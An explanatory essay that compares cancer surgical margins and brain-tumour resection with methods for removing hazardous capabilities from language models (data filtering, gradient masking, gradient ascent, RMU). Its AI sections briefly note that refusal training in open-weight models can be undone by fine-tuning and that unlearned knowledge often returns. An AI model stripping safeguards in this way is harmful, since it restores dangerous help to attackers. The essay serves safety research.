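# Surgical margins and brain mapping as a model for removing dangerous capabilities from AI

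## The shared problem: removing a harmful part without destroying what surrounds it

Capability removal is any method meant to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model unable to do something, usually something dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Developers can attempt it before, during or after training. Useful abilities lie close to the dangerous ones, and removal tends to damage both. Cancer surgeons face a similar problem. They remove some of the healthy tissue around a tumour because cancer cells can lie beyond its visible edge, but the patient may lose function as a result. Surgeons have decades of trials and follow-up studies on how much tissue to remove, while work on removing capabilities from language models is only a few years old, so the surgical findings may be worth examining.

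A glioma, a tumour that grows from the brain's supporting cells, can form in the left frontal lobe beside the tissue that produces speech. A scan shows a mass, but tumour cells have usually spread into brain that looks normal. If the surgeon stops at the visible edge, some of those cells stay behind and the tumour will probably grow back, but cutting a centimetre further may leave the patient unable to find words. Neurosurgeons call brain tissue eloquent if losing it causes a noticeable deficit, for instance in speech or movement.

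Useful and dangerous knowledge can overlap in a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, points out that modelling vaccine candidates relies on much the same mechanics as making a virus more transmissible. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad exam of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. It retained its knowledge of college biology but lost introductory virology, the exam subject closest to the target.

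### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Large models have billions of them, set by training rather than by hand. During pretraining, the developer's software runs an enormous body of text through the network and calculates the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts each next token (a word or part of one). The software then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and shifts the weights slightly the opposite way. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

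A trained model doesn't store its knowledge of virology in a separate place. The same artificial neurons serve many unrelated concepts, as Ronchetti explains, so a change aimed at one concept can disturb others. Refusal training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. Proud and Fram (2026) note in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that anyone who can download a model's weights can remove its refusals with a small fine-tuning run, because the underlying ability is still there. This is why researchers are interested in removing the ability itself.

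### Three ways to remove a capability

Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A keyword list or a small classifier scores each document, and the developer drops those that score too high. Careful labelling costs too much at the scale of pretraining, and hazardous passages often sit inside harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of the hazardous biology it was meant to find, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. A looser filter would have kept more useful text but let more hazardous text through.

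A developer can also let the model learn the dangerous material but confine it to weights that are easy to delete. Shilov and colleagues call their technique for this Selective Gradient Masking. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads (units that relate the words of a passage to one another) and 64 of 2,048 hidden units for Spanish. Text labeled as Spanish could change only the reserved weights. They switched those weights off for some of the English text, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Unlabeled text could change all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

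This approach is attractive because it tolerates labelling errors. Spanish text that the labelling missed still mostly changed the reserved weights, whereas under filtering the whole network would have learned Spanish from it. However, in a larger experiment on Wikipedia, training on general knowledge was about 6% slower. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a related design, GRAM, which adds a separate removable module for each category of risky knowledge, so that one training run can replace several filtered models. Anthropic, which developed GRAM with collaborators at AE Studio, has not applied it to its production models and is unsure whether it ever will. Surgery has no equivalent to these methods, since a surgeon cannot arrange beforehand for a tumour to grow in a part of the body that can be safely removed.

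Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skill. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes the ideal as a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted material. Retraining is expensive, and even finding the material can take a lot of work. Liu gives the example of tracking down every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens. Most unlearning methods therefore start from a forget set of examples showing what the model should lose and a retain set showing what it should keep.

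The choice of these sets matters a great deal. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from research papers and used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected harmless biology text to retain, but found that the method worked better with retain text unlike the target, because it did not teach the removed knowledge back. The retain set therefore did nothing specific to protect introductory virology, so it is not surprising that the model lost it.

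### Gradient ascent and RMU

Gradient ascent is ordinary training run backwards. For a passage with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the true next token. Training moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla\ell(\theta)$, with $\eta$ a small step size. Gradient ascent moves them to $\theta + \eta\nabla\ell(\theta)$ on the forget set, so the model gets steadily worse at predicting that text.

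The weakness is that a model can get worse at predicting a text in many ways. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* gives the example of making "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". A model might lose the fact, its understanding of the word "capital", or its expectation that a noun comes next. When the researchers made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, it also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. In *Eraser* (2024), a Llama 2 model that had undergone gradient ascent on bomb-making text could no longer give specific uses for potassium nitrate, a common ingredient, though the original model had listed nine. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call such methods notoriously unstable at scale. A common remedy is to add ordinary training on the retain set alongside the ascent.

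Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internals instead of its predictions. As text passes through a network, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, its representation of the text so far. RMU picks a layer and trains the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2 .$$

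Here $h(x)$ is the edited model's representation of $x$, $h_0(x)$ is the original model's, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a scale. The first term pushes the representations of everything in the forget set towards one meaningless point. The second keeps the representations of the retain set close to the originals, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) illustrates the effect with a fictional author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If RMU sends both facts to the same point, later layers cannot distinguish the parents, and the model has to give the same answer about both. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this scrambling lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to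 wrong answers or nonsense. The Zephyr-7B scores come from an earlier form of the method named CUT, which pushed representations towards those of a self-described novice in the subject rather than towards a random point.

Whether scrambling destroys knowledge or only makes it hard to reach is a separate matter, and further training often brings the knowledge back.

### The terms of the trade-off

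In surgery, the margin is the healthy tissue removed around a tumour. The AI counterpart is the harmless material removed around the hazardous target. Li and colleagues deliberately built something like a margin into their test. They sorted biology into general knowledge to keep, expert topics such as reconstructing viruses from genetic sequences, and weapons recipes. Their method removes the expert topics in order to remove the recipes too, partly because a public test containing recipes would help attackers. Filters also have margins. Shilov and colleagues compared a weak Wikipedia filter that dropped only biology articles with a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. A wider margin removes more boundary knowledge, which is the harmless knowledge closest in subject to the target.

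Residual hazard is the dangerous ability that remains after removal, or that someone can restore. The possibility of restoration makes it hard to measure, since a low score on one test may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way. Proud and Fram therefore define success by the worst result across a range of attacks and question formats. Collateral loss is the useful ability that the removal destroys, such as the virology knowledge that Zephyr-7B lost.

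Every method has a setting that trades residual hazard against collateral loss, such as the weight $\alpha$ in RMU, the number of unlearning steps, or the score at which a filter drops a document. Varying this setting traces a curve, and the operating point is the point on that curve that a developer chooses. Published comparisons often obscure this tradeoff. Shkabrii and colleagues observe that most test a single version of each model, which shows only one point per method, and that the best-scoring method can change with the rule for picking that version. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators decide in advance how much of the target's influence may remain, how much usefulness must survive, and how much change is acceptable elsewhere. There may be no acceptable operating point. Proud and Fram tried several unlearning methods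 on harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and no method did all three of removing the skill, withstanding attack and preserving neighbouring skills.

Some of these terms match their surgical originals much better than others.

| In surgery | In AI models | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | Hazardous capability | Loose: a pathologist can recognise tumour cells under a microscope, while a capability shares its weights with harmless ones |
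| Margin | Harmless material removed around the target | Loose: surgeons measure in millimetres, and subjects have no agreed unit of distance |
| Eloquent tissue | Boundary knowledge worth keeping | Loose: tissue has a place in the body, knowledge only a nearness in subject |
| Tumour left behind | Residual hazard | Close: either can escape the first check |
| Recurrence | Relearning of a removed ability | Loose: tumour cells regrow unaided, while a capability needs further training to return |
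| Lost function | Collateral loss | Close: both appear as a drop between tests before and after |
| Choice of how far to cut | Operating point | Close: both trade one harm against another |

### Where the comparison comes from

Researchers who edit models already use surgical terms. In 2024, Liu listed "model surgery" among the terms related to unlearning. In *LLM Neurosurgeon* (2025), Patil, Zhou and colleagues remove topics from a model with sparse autoencoders, which break its internal activity into separate features. A tool for manipulating weights is called *BrainSurgery* (2026), and Ronchetti calls one of his procedures "Closed-Form Weight Surgery".

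*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* calls for "precise surgery rather than a lobotomy". Most unlearning methods first damage the model's other abilities, then try to repair them by training on the retain set. The researchers found it better to avoid the damage by changing a weight only when unlearning the forget set and training on the retain set would move it in the same direction. They combined this rule with other techniques and report a 40% improvement over the best earlier method they tested. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) describes the full method.

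All these works take a name or an image from surgery, but none published so far appears to extend the comparison to margins, brain mapping or patient follow-up. Ronchetti comes closest with the word "boundary", though he specifies that it describes how he paired his test questions, not a measured distance inside the model. The fuller comparison is therefore an aid to analysis, not an established method. A trial that finds a narrow margin sufficient around a skin cancer gives a developer no basis for deciding how much virology to delete. It may still offer a sound way to set up the question, because it records recurrence and lost function in the same patients over the same years.

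## What wider margins achieve when a tumour has an edge

Many cancers of the breast and skin, unlike the brain tumour glioblastoma, grow as a lump or patch with an edge that a surgeon can aim to clear. The case for cutting well beyond that edge assumes that a wider cut leaves fewer cancer cells behind, that fewer remaining cells lead to fewer recurrences, and that fewer recurrences lead to fewer deaths. Surgeons acted on all three assumptions for much of the twentieth century. A developer who removes harmless biological knowledge from a model to be sure of removing the dangerous part relies on similar reasoning, so the results of surgeons' later tests of each assumption are relevant to AI.

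### How a pathologist measures a margin

A lumpectomy removes a breast tumour and some of the tissue around it. The surgeon marks the specimen with clips or stitches to show which way it faced. Laboratory staff then paint its outer surface with ink, slice it and examine thin sections under a microscope, where the ink is still visible and shows where the surgeon cut. *Preoperative Localization and Surgical Margins in Conservative Breast Surgery* defines margin width as the distance between the inked surface and the nearest cancer cell.

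A margin is positive if ink touches cancer cells, which implies that the surgeon cut through the tumour. It is close if cancer lies near the ink without touching it, usually within 1 or 2 mm, and clear (or negative) if the nearest cancer is further away. Hospitals and researchers use different cut-offs. Michael, Broggio and colleagues (2026), in *Distant recurrence and margin involvement in invasive breast cancer*, count any margin under 1 mm as "involved". They found 673 patients with involved margins in Greater Manchester, but ink touched the tumour in only 193 of them. The rest had clear margins under the usual American definition.

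The pathologist examines only a small sample of the surface. A section on a slide is a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, and the slices it comes from are usually several millimetres apart. A clear margin therefore means that the sample had no cancer near the ink. Cancer may still lie between the slices or further out in the breast. A set of test questions about a dangerous subject samples a model's knowledge in much the same way.

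The amount of tumour at a positive margin also varies widely. *Preoperative Localization* cites work from 1996 in which cancer returned in the breast within five years in 28% of patients with positive margins, 9% of those whose cancer touched the ink in only a few spots, 2% of those with close margins and 3% of those with clear ones. These were small studies from an earlier era of treatment, but they suggest that a large amount of tumour at the edge is much worse than a trace, and that a narrow clear margin can do as well as a wide one.

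### What removing the whole breast achieved

For decades the standard operation for breast cancer was the Halsted radical mastectomy, which removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. In 1971 the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), a North American trials group, began testing whether women needed so much surgery. Its B-04 trial compared the radical operation with total mastectomy, which removes the breast but leaves the chest muscles. Surgeons performing total mastectomies in this trial usually left the lymph nodes too.

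*Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002) found no advantage from radical mastectomy, the larger operation, among 1,079 women whose nodes had seemed free of cancer. The hazard ratio for death after total mastectomy alone, compared with radical mastectomy, was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.23. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, and 1 means equal rates. The interval leaves room for a difference of a few percentage points in either direction.

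Another NSABP trial, B-06, tested whether surgeons had to remove the whole breast. Starting in 1976, its investigators randomly assigned 1,851 women to total mastectomy, lumpectomy with radiotherapy to the breast, or lumpectomy alone. The 20-year figures below come from *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing total mastectomy, lumpectomy, and lumpectomy* (2002) and two later reviews, *Locoregional Management of Breast Cancer* and *De-escalating breast and axillary surgery in breast cancer*.

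| Treatment in B-06 | Local recurrence | Alive at 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total mastectomy | 10% | 47% |
| Lumpectomy and radiotherapy | 14.3% | 46% |
| Lumpectomy alone | 39.2% | 46% |

The high recurrence rate after lumpectomy alone supports the claim that a smaller operation leaves more cancer cells behind. Surgeons in the trial had the edges checked during the operation and performed a mastectomy if the edges contained cancer, so the recurrences after lumpectomy arose in breasts where the edge had looked clean. Some may have been new tumours, but a clear margin evidently did not mean that the breast was free of cancer. The next premise also holds, since removing or irradiating the remaining breast tissue prevented most of these recurrences.

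But survival was almost identical. One likely reason is that surgeons can often treat a recurrence in the breast with another operation, while most deaths come from cancer that has spread to other organs, sometimes before the first operation. More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Margin status, re-excision, and completion mastectomy after oncoplastic versus conventional breast-conserving surgery* cites a large cohort in which removing both breasts greatly reduced cancer in the second breast but did not reduce deaths from breast cancer.

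Local recurrence can affect survival. *Radiotherapy of early‐stage breast cancer* describes a pooled analysis of 78 trials with 42,000 patients, in which radiotherapy after breast-conserving surgery lowered recurrence in the breast by 19 percentage points and raised overall survival by more than 5. Preventing four recurrences saved about one life. In B-06, radiotherapy lowered recurrence by 25 points, which at that rate would save about six women in a hundred. Among women with clear margins in B-06, the hazard ratio for death with radiotherapy was 0.91, and the confidence interval, 0.77 to 1.06, includes a benefit of that size.

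The radiotherapy of the time may also have caused deaths that hid part of its benefit. *Hypothesis*, a paper on radiotherapy and breast cancer mortality, reports that in the two lumpectomy groups, 198 women who had radiotherapy died of breast cancer, compared with 242 who did not have it. But 85 women who had radiotherapy died of other causes, compared with 62 who did not, possibly because the older technique also irradiated the heart. So fewer recurrences seem to lead to fewer deaths, but deaths fall much less than recurrences, and harm from the treatment can cancel the benefit.

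B-06 provides little evidence about how wide a margin should be. Its investigators required only that no tumour touch the edge of the removed tissue, and *Imaging-Assisted Large-Format Breast Pathology* notes that they neither reported nor controlled the distance between the tumour and that edge. The trial also compared removing a lump with removing a breast, whereas most surgeons now choose between margins that differ by a millimetre or two.

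### No ink, or one millimetre

In 2014 a panel from two American societies, one of cancer surgeons and one of radiation oncologists, set a margin rule for invasive breast cancer treated with lumpectomy and whole-breast radiotherapy. Moran, Schnitt and colleagues wrote in *Society of Surgical Oncology-American Society for Radiation Oncology consensus guideline on margins* that "no ink on tumor" is enough. Monica Morrow, a surgeon on the panel, argued in The ASCO Post's *SSO-ASTRO Margin Guideline* that the evidence did not support fixed minimums of 1 mm, 5 mm or 1 cm and that hospitals should abandon them.

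The panel relied on a meta-analysis of 33 studies covering 28,162 patients, of whom 1,506 had a recurrence in the treated breast. According to *Novel techniques for intraoperative assessment of margin involvement* (Dumitru, Douek and Benson, 2018), the odds of recurrence were 2.44 times as high with positive margins as with negative ones. Among negative margins, the analysis found no statistical evidence that 2 mm or 5 mm did better than 1 mm after adjustment for length of follow-up.

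This is weaker evidence against wide margins than it first appears. Almost all the studies were retrospective, and the analysis compared studies that had used different cut-offs, not patients assigned to different widths. The odds ratio for a 5 mm cut-off against 1 mm was 0.65, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.26, so a substantial benefit from 5 mm remains possible. The comparison most relevant to the "no ink" rule had even less data. Only five studies accepted any distance above zero as negative, and their odds ratio against the 1 mm studies was 1.47 (0.67 to 3.20). Pinder (2024) points out that the analysis therefore never established whether "no ink" was adequate. Dumitru and colleagues explain that the Association of Breast Surgery in the United Kingdom chose 1 mm instead, partly for this reason.

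A later meta-analysis of 55,302 women supported a 2 mm margin. Fitzal (2018), in *Post SABCS local therapy and radiology*, reports that recurrence was significantly lower with wider margins at each cut-off in the meta-analysis's statistical models. But the crude five-year recurrence rates for margins of 1, 2 and 5 mm were 3.5%, 3.3% and 3.2%. Fitzal also doubts that anyone can measure a margin to the millimetre after repeat surgery, which a median of 41% of patients had in those studies. Fitzal prefers to keep the "no ink" rule until a trial compares widths directly.

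Michael and colleagues have since made the fullest case for 1 mm. They followed 3,270 patients in Greater Manchester, 2,030 of whom had breast-conserving surgery, for a median of just over five years. After adjustment for tumour stage, grade and treatment, patients in the breast-conserving group with a final margin under 1 mm had a hazard ratio of 2.16 for local recurrence and 1.73 for distant recurrence (cancer that has spread beyond the breast and nearby nodes), compared with those whose margins were over 2 mm. In national registry data on 16,420 women, 5.6% of those with a margin under 1 mm died of breast cancer, compared with 3.4% of those with a wider margin. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.28. Michael and colleagues conclude that guidelines should require at least 1 mm.

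The distant recurrences matter most in this case, because the 2014 panel considered only recurrence in the breast. Distant recurrences usually can't be treated, though local ones often can. In Greater Manchester, across all types of surgery, the five-year risk of distant recurrence was 4.8% with clear margins and 7.1% with involved ones. Even if the margin caused the whole difference, a wider cut would prevent a distant recurrence within five years in about two patients in a hundred.

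The margin may not explain all of this difference. Aggressive tumours are both harder to remove cleanly and more likely to spread. In the registry data, 18% of women with the lowest grade of tumour had margins under 1 mm, compared with 29% of those with the highest grade. The highest grade carried a hazard ratio of 8.91 for death, a far larger effect than that of the margin. Adjusting for grade and stage corrects for some of this, but a pathologist's grade doesn't capture everything about how a tumour behaves. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot prove cause. They also observe that distant recurrence often appeared without local recurrence first, and take this to mean that cells left at the margin can spread directly. But the same pattern would appear if a narrow margin were only a sign of an aggressive tumour.

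The figures of 2.16 and 1.73 also combine margins that touched ink with margins that didn't, while the two standards disagree only about the second group. When Michael and colleagues left out patients with ink on tumour, the hazard ratio for local recurrence was 1.56 (interval 1.10 to 2.38). This is their most direct evidence against the American rule, and it suggests some extra risk between the ink and 1 mm. But an earlier meta-analysis by members of the same team complicates the choice of 1 mm. Its hazard ratio for distant recurrence was 1.31 for margins up to 1 mm and 1.40 for margins between 1 and 2 mm, both compared with margins over 2 mm. Each estimate came from only two studies, but together they show no sudden fall in risk at 1 mm.

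In 2014, by contrast, the Cambridge Breast Unit began to accept a margin under 1 mm on one side of the specimen, provided that no ink touched tumour and the other sides were wider. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Rate Following Breast Conservation Surgery*, followed 372 women treated under this policy. Over a median of 5.2 years, only six had a recurrence in the breast. The policy spared 26 women another operation, which cut reoperations by a third. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was safe, but six recurrences are too few to show that. The cancer recurred in one of the 26 women with close margins (about 4%), one of the 14 with positive margins (about 7%) and four of the 332 with wider margins (about 1%). These rates slightly favour requiring 1 mm, although the differences may be due to chance.

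Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh a small and uncertain risk against the harm of another operation. Under the *Recommendations* of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidelines for England, surgeons should offer more surgery when ink touches tumour. When the gap is under 1 mm, they should only consider it, after discussing the benefits and risks with the patient. According to NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee chose 1 mm over 2 mm because the evidence did not distinguish between the two, and because repeat surgery brings pain, infection, stress and a worse appearance. The committee had no evidence on quality of life or patient-reported outcomes, so it relied on its members' experience to judge these.

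### Melanoma, where a cut can be too narrow

No trial has randomly assigned breast cancer patients to the narrow margins now in dispute, which differ by only a millimetre or two. Investigators have run randomised trials of the competing widths for melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells. A melanoma surgeon measures the margin on the skin with a ruler before cutting, so investigators can assign the width at random. These margins are in centimetres and describe what the surgeon planned to remove, whereas a breast margin is what the pathologist measures afterwards.

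In a British trial of 900 people with melanomas at least 2 mm thick, surgeons removed either 1 cm or 3 cm of skin around the tumour. Thomas and colleagues reported the first results in 2004, after a median follow-up of five years. The cancer had returned near the original site or in nearby lymph nodes for 168 people in the 1 cm group and 142 in the 3 cm group, a hazard ratio of 1.26. More people in the 1 cm group had died of melanoma, 128 against 105, but that difference could have been due to chance.

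At five years, the trial had provided good evidence on recurrence but only a hint about deaths from melanoma. Hayes and colleagues published a longer follow-up in 2016, after a median of almost nine years. By then, 194 people in the 1 cm group had died of melanoma, compared with 165 in the 3 cm group. The hazard ratio was 1.24, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.53. Deaths from all causes, 253 against 241, still did not differ significantly.

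A Scandinavian-led trial compared 2 cm and 4 cm surgical margins in 936 people whose melanomas were more than 2 mm thick. Gillgren and colleagues found in 2011 that 65% of each group were alive after five years. After a median follow-up of nearly 20 years, doubling the margin had made no detectable difference to survival. Utjés and colleagues reported in 2019 that 304 people in the 2 cm group and 317 in the 4 cm group had died, a hazard ratio of 0.98.

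For thick melanomas, a 1 cm margin appears to be too narrow and a 4 cm margin wider than necessary. The trials don't show exactly where the benefit ends, because neither compared 1 cm directly with 2 cm. A newer international trial, MelMarT-II, was designed to make that comparison. The British trial also predates routine testing of nearby lymph nodes at the first operation, so the harm from a narrow margin may be different today.

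### Where the benefit levels off

In both cancers the benefit of cutting wider is largest at the start. Clearing the edge of a breast tumour is associated with about half the risk of recurrence, but each further millimetre adds little or no benefit that researchers can reliably detect. The point at which the benefit levels off depends on how the disease grows, so researchers could not have worked out the right distance for melanoma from the breast cancer results. Wang and colleagues explain that ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, often grows in patches with gaps between them, which makes a clean edge less reassuring. The American societies and NICE both use a 2 mm margin for DCIS. *The Impact of Surgical Margin Distance on Local Recurrence and Survival* covers 185 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat. Patients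 with margins over 1 mm had about half the recurrence risk of those with narrower clear margins, while positive margins carried about ten times the risk of narrow clear ones.

Narrow margins in breast surgery also depend on the treatment that follows. Radiotherapy reaches cancer cells scattered through the breast that a slightly wider cut would miss. Even a much wider cut can leave enough of these cells behind for the cancer to return, and *Do All Patients Require Radiotherapy after Breast-Conserving Surgery?* lists trials in which radiotherapy reduced recurrence after wide excision. In a Scottish trial where surgeons aimed for a 1 cm margin, the cancer returned locally in 24.5% of women without radiotherapy and 5.8% with it. In a Milan trial where surgeons removed a whole quadrant of the breast, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

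But radiotherapy can't make up for a failure to clear the edge. According to the guideline reproduced in Guideline Central's *Margins For Breast-Conserving Surgery With Whole-Breast Irradiation In Stages I And II* (2014), positive margins at least double the risk of recurrence in the breast, and neither an extra dose of radiation nor drug treatment removes that added risk. Radiotherapy seems to work best on the small amount of disease that remains after a clean excision. It also matters less when the risk is already low. In a trial of women over 70 with small tumours who took the hormone-blocking drug tamoxifen, 4% had a local recurrence after five years without radiotherapy, against 1% with it.

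Surgeons can also achieve clear margins more often without removing more tissue. Dumitru and colleagues describe a Dutch trial of 134 patients with tumours large enough to feel. Some surgeons located the tumour by touch and others used ultrasound during the operation. Margins were clear in 94% of the ultrasound group and 83% of the touch group, and the surgeons who used ultrasound removed less tissue.

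## What cutting further achieves when a tumour has no edge

Surgeons could compare margins in breast cancer and melanoma because those tumours have an edge to measure from. Glioblastoma, the most common and most aggressive glioma, has no edge. Its cells thin out into working brain, so every operation leaves some behind. Neurosurgeons therefore measure how much abnormal tissue remains, and ask whether leaving less of it helps patients live longer. Most of the evidence comes from comparing patients whose surgeons chose to remove different amounts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of removing more from differences between the tumours.

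### Where the tumour stops on a scan

Before surgery, the patient has a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan with an injected dye. The dye leaks out where the tumour has damaged the barrier between blood and brain, so that part of the tumour appears bright. Doctors call this part the contrast-enhancing tumour, and it is the usual target of surgery. A larger zone often surrounds it. This zone doesn't take up the dye but looks abnormal on a FLAIR scan, an MRI setting that highlights excess fluid in tissue.

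*Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma* (Harper, Perryman and colleagues, 2026) describes this outer zone as a mixture of swelling, reactive changes and tumour cells, with fewer tumour cells further out. The cells spread along nerve fibres and blood vessels, and post-mortem studies cited in *The ATLAS/NOA-29 study protocol* (Schneider, Potthoff and colleagues, 2025) have found them in the opposite half of the brain.

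Even so, 80 to 90% of recurrences appear within 2 cm of the surgical cavity, which is the main argument for cutting wider. The cells in the outer zone also seem to resist radiotherapy and chemotherapy better than those in the core, so later treatment is less likely to clear them than to clear stray cells in a breast.

One study in Harper and colleagues' review suggests a limit to this argument, because cutting wider may have partly changed where the tumours returned. The study covered 131 patients with tumours away from eloquent tissue, and in some of them surgeons cut 1 to 2 cm into normal-looking brain. In those patients, tumours came back less often near the cavity and more often elsewhere in the brain. Median survival was 19 months with the wider cut and 17 months without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

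### Measuring what remains

Surgeons used to report the extent of resection as a percentage, but the same percentage can leave very different amounts of tumour. Removing 95% leaves 3 mL of a 60 mL tumour but 0.3 mL of a 6 mL tumour. There is also no agreed target percentage for the outer zone. In the studies that Harper and colleagues reviewed, the threshold for a survival benefit ranged from removing about 20% of the FLAIR abnormality to removing more than 50%.

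Karschnia, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic validation of a new classification system for extent of resection*, compared the two measures in 744 patients. When they put both into one statistical model, the volume of enhancing tumour left behind still predicted survival, but the percentage removed did not. They therefore based their classification on residual volume alone. The classification is named after Response Assessment in Neuro-Oncology (RANO), an international effort to standardise how doctors measure brain tumours.

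| RANO class | Enhancing tumour left | Surrounding abnormal tissue left |
|---|---|---|
| 1: supramaximal | None | At most 5 mL |
| 2A: maximal, complete | None | More than 5 mL |
| 2B: maximal, near total | At most 1 mL | Any amount |
| 3A: submaximal, subtotal | More than 1 mL, up to 5 mL | Any amount |
| 3B: submaximal, partial | More than 5 mL | Any amount |
| 4: biopsy | Surgeon takes only a sample | Surgeon takes only a sample |

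The boundary between classes 1 and 2A is the least reliable. Karschnia and colleagues chose 5 mL by checking which cut-offs separated longer from shorter survival in their own patients. This method tends to exaggerate the difference in survival, although an earlier study had arrived at a similar figure of 5.4 mL. The boundary also depends on a measurement that specialists find difficult. When seven hospitals measured the same 12 sets of scans taken after surgery, their agreement was 0.93 for the remaining enhancing tumour, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.59 for the surrounding tissue.

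### Survival in the original study and in a whole population

Karschnia and colleagues reported median survival of 29, 19, 16 and 10 months for classes 1 to 4. On those figures, removing tissue beyond the enhancing tumour raised median survival from 19 to 29 months, a far larger gain than any glioblastoma drug provides.

Johnstad, Reinertsen and colleagues (2026), in *Population-based validation of the RANO categories for extent of resection in glioblastoma*, found a much smaller survival difference. They studied 470 consecutive patients at two hospitals, one in Norway and one in Sweden, each of which treats everyone with the disease in its area. Median survival was 16, 15, 11 and 6 months in classes 1 to 4 respectively, a difference of about one month between classes 1 and 2.

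Part of the gap comes from a change of definition. The 29-month figure is for an earlier version of class 1, which also required the surgeon to have removed at least 60% of the surrounding abnormal tissue. Under the final definition, which Johnstad and colleagues used, median survival for class 1 in the original study was 24 months, five months longer than for class 2.

Another part comes from the choice of patients. The original study drew on seven specialist centres in Europe and the United States, and Karschnia and colleagues estimate that they included fewer than half of the eligible patients at those centres. They required at least three months of follow-up, which probably excluded many people who died soon after surgery. All 744 patients in the survival analysis had received the standard course of radiotherapy with the drug temozolomide, which doctors tend to reserve for people fit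 enough to tolerate it. In the Nordic study, only 212 of the 470 patients started that course.

Johnstad and colleagues analysed those 212 separately, which makes a fairer comparison possible.

| Median survival in months | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karschnia and colleagues, earlier definition | 29 | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| Karschnia and colleagues, final definition | 24 | 19 | 15 | 10 |
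| Johnstad and colleagues, all patients | 16 | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| Johnstad and colleagues, standard course started | 19 | 19 | 16 | 13 |

Among patients who started the same treatment, the results for classes 2 and 3 were nearly the same in both studies. Much of the general shortfall in the Nordic figures therefore seems to reflect who received full treatment. But class 1 had a five-month advantage over class 2 in the original study and none in the Nordic one. Only 18 Nordic patients were in class 1, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

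### Small tumours and wide resections

Neither Nordic hospital had a policy of cutting beyond the enhancing tumour, yet 35 patients had a supramaximal (class 1) resection. They made up 27% of the patients with no enhancing tumour left, compared with 21% at the specialist centres in the original study.

The size of the tumours explains how patients reached class 1. The median enhancing tumour was 6 mL in class 1, compared with 30 mL in the whole cohort, and the median FLAIR abnormality before surgery was 15 mL, compared with 63 mL. A patient who starts with 15 mL of abnormal tissue needs to lose only 10 mL to meet the 5 mL limit, and an ordinary operation may remove that much incidentally. Starting from 63 mL, the surgeon would need to remove 58 mL, much of it perhaps in brain that controls movement or speech. The class 1 tumours also lay closer to the surface, and only 3% of these patients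 had more than one tumour site, compared with 14% in class 2.

These differences can make a wide cut look beneficial even if it does nothing. Suppose that people with small tumours live 24 months and people with large ones live 14, however much the surgeon removes. If small tumours account for 80% of wide resections but only 20% of narrower ones, average survival is 22 months after a wide resection and 16 months after a narrower one. The surgery did not cause this six-month difference. The size of the tumour affects both the treatment and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding.

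After adjusting for the differences they had measured, including tumour volume and depth, age, general fitness and later treatment, Johnstad and colleagues found a hazard ratio for death of 0.62 in class 1 compared with class 2. The original study's adjusted result was almost the same, at 0.63 when converted to the same comparison. A ratio that low suggests a substantial benefit, and it is the best evidence in the Nordic data for wider resection.

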